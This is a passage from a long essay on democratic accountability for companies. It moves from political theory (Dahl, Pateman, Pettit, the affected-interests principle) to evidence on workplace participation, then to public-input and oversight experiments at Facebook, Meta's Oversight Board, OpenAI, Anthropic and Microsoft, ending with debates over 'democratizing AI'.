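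Property rights raise a separate objection, since investors paid for the company and people normally decide what happens to things they own. Dahl answered that owning shares may entitle someone to an income without entitling them to govern other people. He added that the old moral defence of property, that people have a right to what they make by their own labour, favours the workers at least as much as someone who bought shares from a previous shareholder. An investor could fairly reply that the workers accepted their contracts, and that transferring control to them would take away something he had paid for. This reply has much less force against outside oversight, because an inspector who can stop an unsafe product leaves the company in its owners' hands. Dodd had already observed that railroads operated under far-reaching limits on the use of their property.

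Coercion is the difference between states and companies that is hardest to discount. A state can imprison people, while a company can usually do no worse than fire a disobedient employee. Anderson would say that being fired is severe enough to make obedience unfree. Companies also rely on the state, because courts enforce their contracts and police remove fired employees who refuse to leave. But voters already have some control over that force, because their legislature writes the laws on contracts, employment and trespass. A defender of ordinary companies can say that democracy belongs in the making of those laws.

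These replies support some check on employers better than they support Dahl's full conclusion. Employers can still harm workers, but dismissal is less severe than prison, which may justify weaker democratic rights at work than in the state, such as seats on a board.

### People outside the company

Even if Pateman and Dahl were right about everything, they would have shown only that workers should have votes, not that anyone outside the company should oversee it. Pateman argued that participation educates the people who take part, which is no reason to choose outsiders over workers. Dahl assumed that only people who must obey a decision should make it, which counts against giving outsiders a say.

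Giving workers a vote in how their company is run might do little to protect people outside it. The employees of a chemical plant may want cleaner air because they breathe it, but if the waste flows to a town fifty miles downstream, they share the owners' interest in cheap disposal. AI researchers who hold shares in their employer have a similar reason to favour an early release. James Mill's warning about overseers who profit from the abuse they are supposed to prevent applies to these researchers too.

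Criminals could use an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, forcing it to postpone a patient's operation. If the patient has never used the model, does not work for the developer and owns none of its shares, she cannot protect herself by resigning or cancelling a subscription. Any argument that she, or somebody acting for her, is entitled to question the developer's decisions needs a premise that Pateman and Dahl did not supply.

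One candidate is the affected-interests principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *After the Revolution?* (1970), Dahl called it very likely the best general principle for deciding whom to include, though he found it less helpful than it first appeared. The principle plainly includes the patient, since the developer's choice of safeguards affected her health.

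The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it would include almost everyone. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane pointed out that it would entitle anyone who buys petrol to take part in the meetings of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states. They used this example to show how hard it is to say who should take part when no existing political community settles the question. Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) adds that who is affected depends on what is decided, so nobody can draw up the list of voters beforehand. To be safe, the list would have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for many questions means most of the world.

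Robert Nozick raised a more basic objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), using the example of a woman with four suitors. Her choice of husband affects all four men deeply, but it would be absurd to give them a vote. The example shows that a strong interest in a decision does not always create a right to share in it. But it does not help the AI developer much, because the rejected suitors lost something that was never theirs, whereas the patient had a claim not to be put in danger. A narrower principle, covering only people whom a decision puts at serious risk without their consent, would include the patient but exclude the suitors and a rival company that lost customers to a better model.

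The narrower principle still does not specify how much influence a person should have. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. A hospital patient would have more say over safeguards against cyberattacks than over the price of a subscription. But someone has to measure the stakes, and it should not be the company. In practice, the patient's say might be a vote for the legislature that regulates the company, or a right to be heard by a regulator.

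Philip Pettit objects to domination, or the power to interfere at will, so on his view the patient has a complaint even if no attack ever happens. His standard example, in *Republicanism* (1997), is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a cruel order, but the slave lives well only while the master's mood lasts, and has every reason to flatter him. Similarly, the patient's safety might depend on safeguards that the developer's executives could remove tomorrow. Even if they have excellent intentions, she has to rely on those intentions.

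This is difficult to apply to accidents because Pettit treats interference as more or less deliberate. A storm can ruin someone's plans without dominating them. Unlike the criminals, a careless company does not intend to interfere with the patient. The developer counts as dominating her only if deciding at will how much danger another person must live with is itself a form of power over that person. This seems reasonable when executives know about the danger and choose whether to reduce it, but it is less convincing when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

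Pettit's remedy suits outsiders because they need to be able to contest decisions, but not to consent to or vote on each one. Decision-makers must give reasons that others can challenge, people must have a way to object, and an impartial body must hear their objections and be able to act. A patients' organization that could take the developer before a tribunal would give the patient some of this protection, even if she never attended a hearing. The theory is therefore a strong basis for oversight by courts and regulators, but a weak one for involving large numbers of citizens.

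Grant and Keohane help to explain why existing checks on companies so often miss people like her. In their delegation model, the right to hold the powerful to account belongs to those who entrusted them with power, while in their participation model it belongs to those their actions affect. In a democratic country these are usually the same people, since voters both authorize the government and live under its laws, but in other organizations they can be different people. The World Bank, for example, answers to the governments that fund it, while its critics want it to answer to the poor people its projects affect.

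Shareholders delegate power to a company's managers. Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object when the company gains at outsiders' expense, so accountability to shareholders does not help the patient. States also charter companies, and can supervise them and take them to court. That helps her if she lives in the state concerned. If the developer is American and her hospital is in Kenya, she cannot vote for the legislature that could regulate the developer, and Grant and Keohane warn that even democratic governments are biased against people who are not their citizens.

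Across borders, companies mostly face pressure from customers, investors and public opinion. The patient cannot boycott a product she does not buy, so she would have to rely on others to protest on her behalf. This sometimes works. In the late 1990s activists shamed Nike over conditions in its contractors' factories, although Nike had not necessarily broken any law. But companies with famous brands are more vulnerable to such campaigns than companies few consumers have heard of, and campaigners make mistakes. In 1995 Greenpeace badly damaged Shell's reputation by claiming that an installation Shell planned to sink in the North Sea contained 5,000 tons of oil. Greenpeace later admitted that this figure was far too high.

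The narrow version of the affected-interests principle is the premise that covers the patient most directly, because it depends only on the risk she bears. It does not make her a member of the company or require her to take part in person. A competent regulator could represent her, provided she could complain when it failed. The case for citizens taking part themselves requires either the relational argument or evidence that participation benefits them.

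### Does taking part educate people?

Pateman's evidence that participation makes better citizens was suggestive at best. She relied partly on Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba's *The Civic Culture* (1963), which drew on interviews with about a thousand people in each of five countries. Those who said they had a say in decisions at work also tended to feel more able to influence their government. But people who were already confident may have been more likely to speak up both at work and in politics. Pateman also examined Yugoslavia, where workers' councils had formal authority over enterprises. Many workers had served on them, though managers and specialists tended to dominate the discussions. Yugoslavia's experience showed that elected councils could operate on a large scale, but one-party rule made it hard to tell whether they produced more active citizens.

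Later surveys found the same association that Almond and Verba had found. *Learning about Democracy at Work* (Budd, Lamare and Timming, 2018) linked autonomy and a say in decisions at work to political activity outside work. According to the Illinois News Bureau, the data covered more than 14,000 workers in 27 European countries in 2010 and 2011. With a sample this large, the association is unlikely to be due to chance, but the sample size does not show what causes it.

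Following the same people over time is a better test, because it shows whether their political activity changes after their work does. Adman (2008), in *Does workplace experience enhance political participation?*, followed a nationally representative panel of Swedes and found no effect on political participation. He suggested that earlier studies overestimated the effect because they observed people only once. His result seriously challenges Pateman's argument, although Swedes were already politically active and might have had less to learn than people elsewhere.

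The form of participation may also matter. Greenberg, Grunberg and Daniel (1996), in *Industrial Work and Political Participation*, argued that researchers should stop looking for one simple spillover from work to politics, since taking part directly may have different effects from being represented by somebody else. *High Involvement Work Systems and Political Efficacy* describes a company that introduced a scheme to involve its employees more closely. On average, their sense of political efficacy did not change, but it rose in a department where the scheme had strong support and worked well, and fell in another with bad labour relations and little backing from management. The fall suggests that a badly run scheme can lead people to think that speaking up is pointless.

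Germany's works councils, which employees elect to represent them in dealings with management, present a similar puzzle. *Does employee representation foster employees' experience of workplace democracy?* (2026) used data from East Germany and found that employees with a council experience more democracy at work. According to Jirjahn's *Political spillovers of worker representation* (2025), a series of studies has found that councils and unions influence workers' politics, but researchers disagree about how. Workers may learn self-government from having a say, as Pateman thought, but a union can also influence its members without teaching them self-government, by urging them to vote.

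Juries allow a cleaner comparison, because courts summon people largely by chance and jurors have real power over the result. In *Civic Awakening in the Jury Room* (2002), John Gastil, Eugene Deess and Philip Weiser matched court records from one county in Washington State with the jurors' voting records. After adjusting for past voting, they found that jurors who reached a verdict in a criminal trial voted more often afterwards than jurors who deadlocked, served only as alternates or were sent home during the trial. *Jury Service and Electoral Participation* (2008), a larger study by the same team and a fourth author, covered more than 13,000 jurors in several parts of the country. In that study, voting increased among people who had seldom voted before and had served in criminal cases, but there was no general increase among civil jurors.

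This is probably the best evidence for Tocqueville and Mill's view of juries. It comes from official records rather than self-reports, which people could exaggerate, and it mostly compares people whom the courts had summoned in the same way. But the evidence is narrow because it covers only voting. Mill hoped that jurors would become better at weighing other people's interests, and voting records cannot show whether they did.

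Wu and Paluck (2020), in *Participatory practices at work change attitudes and behavior toward societal authority*, tested Pateman's theory with experiments. The first involved 1,752 workers, nearly all women, in 65 sewing groups at a textile factory in China. The groups normally started the day with a 20-minute talk by their supervisor. For six weeks, Wu and Paluck replaced one talk a week with a discussion in randomly chosen groups. A research assistant asked the workers to discuss problems with their work and announce their own production goals, while the supervisor kept quiet. In the other groups, an assistant watched the usual talk and took notes, so that both sets of workers had a visitor.

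Four weeks after the last meeting, the workers answered a questionnaire on a six-point scale. Those who had held discussions scored 3.87 on deference to authority, against 4.23 for the others. They were also less inclined to believe that people generally get what they deserve (3.86 against 4.10). They reported more interest and participation in politics (4.06 against 3.80) and slightly more participation in family and social life. *Preferences and Perceptions of Workplace Participation* suggests, as do some other writings on the subject, that East Asian workplaces may value participation less, which would make a Chinese factory a demanding place to look for these effects.

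Wu and Paluck repeated the experiment with 172 administrative staff in 32 departments of an American university. This time supervisors led the discussions, after training to listen without interrupting. Two weeks after the meetings ended, deference was again lower, at 2.70 against 2.90 on a seven-point scale. The difference was only narrowly statistically significant (*p* = 0.037), as expected with so few people. Belief in a just world also fell. Wu and Paluck did not ask the American staff about political participation.

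Random assignment makes it much easier to credit the meetings with these changes. The effects were still measurable a month later, which is striking after only two hours of discussion spread over six weeks. But the workers reported on themselves, and Wu and Paluck acknowledge that somebody still needs to observe what such people actually do. A less deferential worker is also not necessarily more public-spirited, because someone who has concluded that the world is unfair might either join a campaign or give up on politics.

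The Chinese workers also thought better of their factory's managers afterward, although the managers had given up no formal authority. Participants' satisfaction is weak evidence that they have gained influence, because a company could earn the same goodwill by listening politely and changing nothing.

Attempts to create new institutions for participation have had less success. In *Reshaping Institutions* (2012), Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel studied an aid programme across 236 villages in Sierra Leone. Villages chosen at random received grants and long-term help in running inclusive meetings, including efforts to involve women and young people. The programme improved local facilities and somewhat increased economic activity, but it had no lasting effect on how villages made decisions or how much women and young people took part.

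Wu and Paluck argue that their meetings were different because they changed something people already did every week with colleagues they knew. If they are right, a company or government that invites strangers to a single event should not expect the same results. But some evidence suggests that a single event can have lasting effects. In September 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care and other national issues in an experiment called America in One Room. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), by James Fishkin and colleagues, compared them with a control group about a year later and reported that the participants had become more engaged in politics and that the two groups had voted differently. Part of the difference may reflect who was willing to travel across the country to talk about politics. Even if the weekend accounted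 for all of it, only about 500 people benefited in a country of more than 300 million.

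## 2009 to 2026: companies that asked the public or appointed a board

In 2009, Facebook offered all its users a vote on its terms of use. It had changed the terms that February, and many users read the new wording as a claim to keep what they had posted even after they closed their accounts. After widespread protest, Facebook restored the old terms and promised its users, then about 175 million people, a say in the next ones.

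### Facebook's votes

Facebook (2009) announced a procedure in which it would publish a proposed policy, collect comments, and then publish a revised version with answers to the most common ones. A proposal that attracted enough comments (more than 7,000, according to Scientific American's *Will Facebook let members vote on proposed changes?*) would go to a vote. The result would bind Facebook if more than 30% of active users voted, and would otherwise be advisory. Facebook excluded the timing and launch of its products from the procedure.

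Thirty per cent of users was then 52.5 million people. One sceptical user wondered whether 50 million people had ever done anything on the site besides play addictive games. Facebook said it did not want a vocal minority to decide for everyone, and that voting would take only a couple of clicks.

In the first vote, in April 2009, users chose between the existing terms and a version Facebook had revised after a month of comments. A binding result now needed 60 million votes, because the site had grown. Ortutay (2009), in *Facebook users' vote ending way short of threshold*, reported about 609,000 votes on the last morning. About three-quarters of voters chose the new terms, according to EPIC's *Facebook Gets Ready to Adopt Terms of Service* (2009), and Facebook adopted them. Because the company and the voters wanted the same terms, the vote did not test what Facebook would do when they disagreed.

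A Facebook official said afterwards that the company would lower the threshold, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, but it never did. The threshold was still 30% when Facebook's head of communications and policy announced a second vote in June 2012 (Schrage, 2012, *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*), and the site by then had more than 900 million users. The Daily Dot reported that 342,632 people voted. Most of them rejected the proposed changes, but Facebook made them anyway.

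In November 2012 Facebook proposed to abolish user votes on its policies and to allow itself to share data with Instagram, which it had recently bought. The proposal drew more than 20,000 comments, enough to force a vote on it. Schrage (2012) reported in *Our Site Governance Vote* that 589,141 of the 668,872 voters, or 88%, wanted to keep the existing policies. But Facebook had passed a billion users, so a binding result required about 300 million votes, and turnout was below 0.07%. Facebook adopted the changes at once, which ended user voting (*Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy*, 2012).

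Facebook was right that a few hundred thousand self-selected voters could not represent a billion users. But its rule let the company's own proposal win whenever too few people voted, and almost nobody votes on a data use policy. A few hundred users drawn by lot and given time to read the documents would have been more representative and much easier to assemble. Facebook first tried something similar a decade later, and it used the results only as advice.

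Researchers quoted by ITPro had already called the 2009 vote "democracy theatre" and suspected that Facebook wanted to appear to involve users in order to ward off criticism. Schrage said that the company had made dozens of substantive changes after reading more than 150,000 comments, and in December 2012 it clarified how it would share data with its affiliates. By that account, users had more effect through comments, which gave them no formal power, than through a voting power they could never use.

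Schrage also argued in June 2012 that regulators had added a new layer of accountability since the votes began. Facebook had agreed to regular privacy audits in a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The Irish data protection authority had also audited it, and as a listed company it now answered to the securities regulator. The argument suited a company about to abolish voting, but it was largely correct about protection. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for violating the settlement, a penalty users could not have imposed by voting. But the fine came seven years later, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of people.

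### The Oversight Board

Facebook's next experiment relied on a few experts. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had suggested a kind of supreme court for difficult questions about what people may post. AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019) reported that the panel's charter gave it authority to overrule him. Facebook picked four co-chairs, then worked with them to choose the other early members. The first twenty, announced in May 2020, included a former prime minister of Denmark and a former editor of the *Guardian*. After that, the charter gave the panel the main role in finding new members. Facebook paid $130 million into a trust and added $150 million in 2022. It cannot take this money back, but the panel needs the company to keep contributing.

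A user who has lost an appeal within Meta (called Facebook until 2021) can take the case to the Board, and Meta can also refer cases itself. Meta must comply with the Board's rulings on whether a post stays up or comes down, unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's general rules. Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly but can reject them.

The Board's best-known case shows that this can amount to real accountability. Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the United States Capitol in January 2021. The Board upheld the decision to suspend him but objected that Facebook's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions, and gave the company six months to choose a penalty it could justify. Facebook chose a two-year suspension and published criteria for letting him return. The case met all of Bovens's conditions,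 since Facebook had to explain itself to a forum that judged the explanation and could make the company act.

Two members of the Board, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that it has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That figure is encouraging, but it counts a small clarification the same as an expensive reform, and "in part" could mean most of a recommendation or very little of it. The Board decides only a tiny fraction of the complaints it receives, as users had sent it more than a million appeals by the end of 2021. Because it can't correct Meta's mistakes one at a time, its influence depends mainly on changing the rules, where it can only advise.

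Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes* describes two cases from September 2026. In one, someone used AI to make a Scottish politician appear to say something vile about refugees and rape. Meta left the video up without a label, partly because none of its "trusted partner" organisations had flagged it. In the other, people ridiculed a volunteer who taught menstrual health by altering an interview with her. Meta's systems automatically closed a complaint and then an appeal, and the company removed the video only after the Oversight Board became involved. The Board called Meta's rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate." But Meta had not accepted many of the Board's earlier recommendations on labelling AI content, so others in the volunteer's position may also have to bring their cases to the Board.

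Meta can also change its rules before the Board comments. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its restrictions on hateful speech. Three months later the Board criticised Meta for acting hastily, but it had no power to delay either change.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* grants that a court-like body can make a company's decisions less arbitrary and force it to reason in public. It argues that such procedures may justify how Meta moderates speech, but not its power to do so. This objection is serious from the relational point of view because, although the Board's members come from many countries, the people who live under their rulings did not choose them and cannot remove them. Someone who wants only protection can overlook this, as long as the Board is independent and has power over the decisions that matter. The Board is fairly independent, but it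 has such power only over individual posts.

### OpenAI's grants and survey

In 2023 OpenAI asked for proposals on how the public could help decide how AI systems should behave. It called the programme "Democratic Inputs to AI," received nearly a thousand applications, and gave ten teams $100,000 each. OpenAI said from the start that it did not intend the results to be binding.

Most of the work went into finding ways to read thousands of people's written opinions and turn them into a policy. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025) describes several of the funded projects, which used language models for much of this work. In one, based on a Taiwanese scheme for public consultation, participants wrote short statements about AI and voted on each other's. A language model then grouped similar arguments together, and the participants discussed one of the resulting priorities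 in more depth. In another project, participants read a briefing, proposed policies and rated each other's views. A model drafted policies from the statements that caused the least disagreement, experts refined the drafts, and the participants voted on them.

In a project called "Generative Social Choice," researchers gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, people's opinions and had it write new statements that it predicted those people would support. In a test on abortion policy, 84% of participants said that the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally." The statements were impressive as summaries, but people can recognise their opinion in a statement without having decided anything, and a model that drafts the options considerably influences the choice. Lazar and Manuali conclude that language models should be kept out of formal democratic decisions,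 though they may help citizens inform themselves and argue with each other.

The teams produced prototypes, and OpenAI formed a group of its own staff to develop them. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes a different method of citizen deliberation, complains that the experiments had no connection to OpenAI's decisions about releasing models, and that the programme was about how systems like OpenAI's could improve democracy rather than whether the company developed them democratically.

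In August 2025, OpenAI published a survey of more than a thousand people in different countries, who ranked possible answers to difficult requests and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared these judgements with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, the company considered revising the document, and it adopted some changes and declined others. The survey affected OpenAI's rules more directly than the grants did, but OpenAI chose the requests, interpreted the disagreements and decided which called for a change.

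### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trained its early Claude models partly with a list of principles in ordinary language, which it called a constitution. A model compared possible answers against a principle, such as avoiding harm, and the training favoured the answer that fitted better. Anthropic's staff wrote the list, borrowing from sources that included the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI to find out what would happen if the public wrote the list.

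About 1,000 American adults took part, chosen to resemble the country in age, sex, income and region. They used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own but cannot reply to each other. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. The organisers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, kept those with support across opinion groups, and reworded them as instructions that a model could train on.

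Anthropic estimated that the public's constitution overlapped with its own by about half. The public's version put more weight on balanced and objective information and on making the system accessible, including to people with disabilities. Its principles also described what a model should do, rather than what it should avoid, more often than Anthropic's did.

Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitution. They did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. They also gave similar answers to political survey questions. The clearest difference was that the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social group, including age, religion and disability. This fits the public's emphasis on impartiality. But this was one comparison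 between two models, and Anthropic's staff might have achieved the same effect by changing the wording themselves.

The Odyssean Institute harshly criticises the exercise, arguing that the organisers told people too little about the task and about how language models work. As evidence, it quotes contributions such as "AI should be more convenient" and "AI should be controlled and have limits". This is partly unfair, because any open call produces vague remarks and the voting was supposed to sort them, but voting could not supply knowledge that none of the voters had. The Institute also points out that the constitution affected only one part of training, so participants had to take everything else about the model as given.

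Little of the 2023 work has a traceable effect on the models of 2026. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used one clause from the public's list to train a released model. That clause, on respect for people with disabilities, entered the constitution for Claude 3 in 2024, several model generations ago. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document, drafted by its own staff, that explains the company's reasoning. The concern for disabled people may well survive in later models, but only as long as Anthropic wants to keep it. OpenAI's grants produced methods and gave its staff experience, but they did not produce any rule that a current model has to follow.

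### Microsoft's comment period

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct in September 2026 and asked everyone for comments, as Facebook had done years earlier. It had already consulted academics and business partners and held focus groups with the public, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). Microsoft planned to revise the draft later that year and use it to guide model development from 2027. No existing model had been trained on it, so comments could still make a difference.

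Microsoft invited opinions on individual provisions and on the whole framework. It asked, for example, whether "human flourishing" is a concrete enough idea to test a model against, and how the code should deal with several AI systems working together. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said in an interview reported in The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* that the company also wanted to know how a model should treat someone in a sensitive state. These are sensible questions, and ordinary people know something about the last one that engineers may not. But Microsoft also asked how AI development can keep advancing within the necessary safety limits, which assumes that it should keep advancing.

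American government agencies make regulations in much the same way, by publishing a draft, taking comments and issuing a final version. But a court can strike down an agency's rule if the agency ignored an important objection. Nobody can do that to Microsoft's code, so someone whose objection goes unanswered has no recourse. If Microsoft published a reply to the main objections, as Facebook promised to do in 2009, outsiders could at least judge its reasons.

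### How much each company handed over

Ovadya and colleagues devised the Democracy Levels, a scale for grading how much of a decision a company or government has transferred to a democratic process. They modelled it on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, where control passes step by step from the driver to the machine. Several of them design such processes for a living and two worked at Meta, so they are not neutral about whether companies should run them. The scale is still useful because "asking the public" can mean many different things.

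The running example is a set of rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people. At L0 the company writes the rules alone. At L1 it asks a democratic process for recommendations, choosing when to ask and about what, and can interpret the answers as it likes. At L2 the process produces finished rules that take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a method it fixed beforehand. At L3 the company has no veto, provided the rules are feasible and within the agreed subject. At L4 it no longer controls the timing, because a stated condition, such as plans to deploy a new model, automatically starts a binding process. At L5 the democratic system also decides when and how such processes take place, usually through several bodies that check each other.

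A company can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues imagine one that is at L2 for releasing models and L4 for setting the rules on how they behave. They graded the Oversight Board and Collective Constitutional AI, and the other grades below apply their definitions.

| Exercise | Who took part | Did the result bind the company? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's votes, 2009–2012 | Any user who chose to vote | Only above 30% turnout, which no vote came near | L4 on paper, L1 in practice |
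| Oversight Board, single posts | Appointed experts | Yes | L4 |
| Oversight Board, general policy | Appointed experts | No, but Meta must reply | L1 |
| Democratic Inputs, 2023 | Ten research teams and their participants | No | L1 at most |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 American adults | No | Arguably L1 |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | Over 1,000 people in several countries | No | L1 at most |
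| Microsoft's comment period, 2026 | Anyone who responds | No | L0 or L1 |

Facebook's grade depends heavily on the conditions attached to its votes. Seven thousand comments required the company to hold a vote, and a large enough turnout would have made the result binding. That meets the definition of L4, but the turnout rule reduced it to L1. Facebook also kept the power to decide whether there would be votes at all, which a company gives up only at L5, and it eventually ended the votes.

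Microsoft's grade depends on what counts as democratic. Ovadya and colleagues require some equality among participants at an essential stage. A comment period, unlike a vote, doesn't meet this requirement, because a trade association can send forty pages from its lawyers while a nurse sends a paragraph, and Microsoft decides how much weight to give each.

Ovadya and colleagues' grade for the Oversight Board is their most questionable. They concede that the board was not designed to be democratically representative, but still put its rulings on posts at L4. That grade makes sense as a measure of how much power Meta gave away, but it is generous as a measure of democracy, since a panel of judges would get the same one. They do assess quality separately, asking, for instance, whether participants are representative, well informed and able to deliberate. They warn that a company that binds itself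 to a badly run process may end up bound to a bad decision.

Small changes would have moved Anthropic's experiment up the scale. Ovadya and colleagues say it could have reached L2 if the company had fixed in advance how it would merge, reword, accept or reject the public's statements. A binding commitment to adopt the outcome would have made it L3. Anthropic might reasonably have refused to bind itself to the outcome of an untested method. That reason becomes weaker each time companies repeat such experiments, yet in 2026 Microsoft promised no more than Anthropic had in 2023.

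### Protection, education and missing values

At L1 the public can warn a company but not stop it. A warning has some value because a company that ignores clear public advice may get bad publicity, but Facebook overrode 88% of its voters in 2012 and kept growing. The exercises also did not cover the decisions with the most potential for harm. No company let participants decide whether to release a model after ambiguous safety tests, or showed them the test results. Facebook explicitly excluded product launches, and the AI companies asked how their models should behave once they existed.

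These exercises could educate only a few people, and most of them not very deeply. Casting 38 votes on a website may take less time than one meeting in Wu and Paluck's factory, and Polis leaves out what John Stuart Mill cared about most, having to reason with people whose interests differ from one's own. The grant projects with live discussion were better in this respect, but all of them worked with small numbers, and none gave participants the real influence that Mill thought such training required. Facebook's votes reached far more people but required even less of each participant.

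A better defence for companies is that these exercises reveal values their own staff had missed, which the evidence partly supports. About half of what Anthropic's participants wanted was not in the constitution its employees had written, and Anthropic used one of the missing principles in a released model. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in response to the survey. AI researchers tend to be young, highly educated and well paid, and they are unlikely to think of everything. This is Dewey's reason for consulting the public, and it applies even when the company keeps the final decision.

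It also justifies less than companies may want. If the purpose is to find missing values, a survey aimed at disabled people, or at patients whose hospitals use the model, would probably find more than a general sample in which each of these groups is small. The method that Anthropic and OpenAI used tends to miss such values, because searching for common ground filters out whatever a minority cares about and the majority does not. A company can also ignore a neglected value after discovering it. Philosophers were arguing in the same years over whether more participation was the right remedy at all, but even its supporters could see that the company still chose the questions in these exercises. An assembly independent of the companies, an idea that returned in 2026, would not have that defect.

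### A similar board for AI companies

Yoshino and Lemos proposed in July 2026 that AI companies set up bodies like the Oversight Board. They were responding to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had written the month before that the industry needed both legislation and stronger self-governance. They agree that legislation is necessary but think it will always lag behind, because by the time lawmakers have dealt with one generation of technology, companies are selling the next.

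Their design concentrates on independence. The company's funding would be irrevocable. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms, and nobody could remove them without cause. The body would control its own membership, draw members from around the world and publish reasons for its decisions. The company would have to follow some of these decisions and respond publicly to the rest. Yoshino and Lemos also want the body to apply standards that the company can't change when they become inconvenient. The Oversight Board uses international human rights law for this, but Yoshino and Lemos would accept a company's own rules if it had committed itself to them beforehand. They criticise Anthropic for publishing a constitution that nobody can enforce. On 1 October the whole Board called for independent oversight in an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have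 To Design It Right* (2026).

Both men are members of the institution they recommend, though they admit that it is "far from perfect." Much of their design is sound. Secure funding and fixed terms make overseers less dependent on the people they oversee, which is a long-standing concern. The Trump case also suggests that a company will sometimes accept an unwelcome ruling from a body it created, which is more than any of the public consultations achieved.

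The Oversight Board's design may not suit the decisions AI companies make. The board mostly reviews a post after Meta has acted, and Meta can restore or delete the post at almost no cost. A model whose weights are public cannot be recalled, and delaying a release might cost a developer billions of dollars. Meta's compliance with rulings on single posts is therefore weak evidence that an AI company would obey an order to delay a release. Human rights law also offers much more guidance on speech and privacy than on how many unexplained test results are acceptable. A board for an AI company would need engineers as well as lawyers, and access to test results before launch.

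Yoshino and Lemos say that AI companies' "architectural decisions" require at least as much accountability as Meta's decisions about content, so they presumably want a board to review more than individual chatbot answers. But they ask only for a "defined remit," and in a voluntary scheme the company defines it. The company could give a board binding power over whether a chatbot was right to refuse a request but exclude the release of new models, as Facebook excluded product launches in 2009. A legislature could prevent this by requiring the board and setting its remit in law.

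## 2020 to 2025: the dispute over democratizing AI

While companies experimented with votes and surveys, philosophers disagreed about whether the public should help govern AI. In 2020, Annette Zimmermann, Elena Di Rosa and Hochan Kim argued that citizens should deliberate together about AI, and others also called for "democratizing" it. Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, published the best-known criticism of these calls in January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

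### What "democratizing AI" can mean

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found that people used the phrase "democratising AI" for four aims: letting more people use AI, letting more people help develop it, sharing its profits, and sharing decisions about how to govern it. A company that halves the price of its chatbot democratizes its use without giving customers a say over the next model.

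These aims can conflict. If most citizens wanted a developer to keep a dangerous model's weights secret, following their wishes would democratize governance but restrict use and development. Seger and colleagues give governance the principal role because there has to be some way to settle trade-offs like this one.

Companies often use "democratizing AI" to mean only widening access to it. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that "democratization" usually means letting businesses use AI rather than giving communities control over it. In *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues cite the Gilbert U-238 Atomic Energy Lab, a 1950s toy that contained real uranium. The toy gave families access to nuclear material but no influence over nuclear policy.

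In *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, Lin distinguishes three forms of governance: government through existing democratic institutions, direct participation by the public, and deliberation by representative groups. She points out that Himmelreich objects only to direct and broad participation. Someone could accept all his objections and still want a legislature to regulate AI companies.

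### Himmelreich's five objections

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes the idea that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He first objects that the idea is poorly grounded, because AI does not need the kind of justification that democracy provides. As Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) explain in *Beyond Participatory AI*, he reasons that participation takes time and money and may lead to worse decisions, so its supporters have to justify it. They could do so if AI coerced people, had pervasive effects on their lives, or drew them into a new system of cooperation. Himmelreich thinks it does none of these. An algorithm that advises a judge is part of a coercive institution, but the court could already send people to prison without it. He likewise attributes the pervasive effects to the society in which people use AI.

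This would remove one reason for citizen participation, but expert oversight does not depend on that reason. Food inspection is justified because bad food makes people ill, whether or not restaurants coerce their customers. The objection weakens the case for expert oversight only if that case rests on the claim that companies govern people, as Anderson said employers do.

Himmelreich also considers broad participation redundant because it overlaps with existing governance. Legislatures, courts and agencies already make and enforce rules on product safety, privacy and discrimination. The objection could apply equally to a new AI inspectorate, which might also duplicate their work. Whether it holds depends on what existing institutions can do. Courts can award damages after an accident, but critics of frontier developers complain that hardly any outsider can stop a release beforehand. An overseer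 with the power to stop releases would therefore not be redundant.

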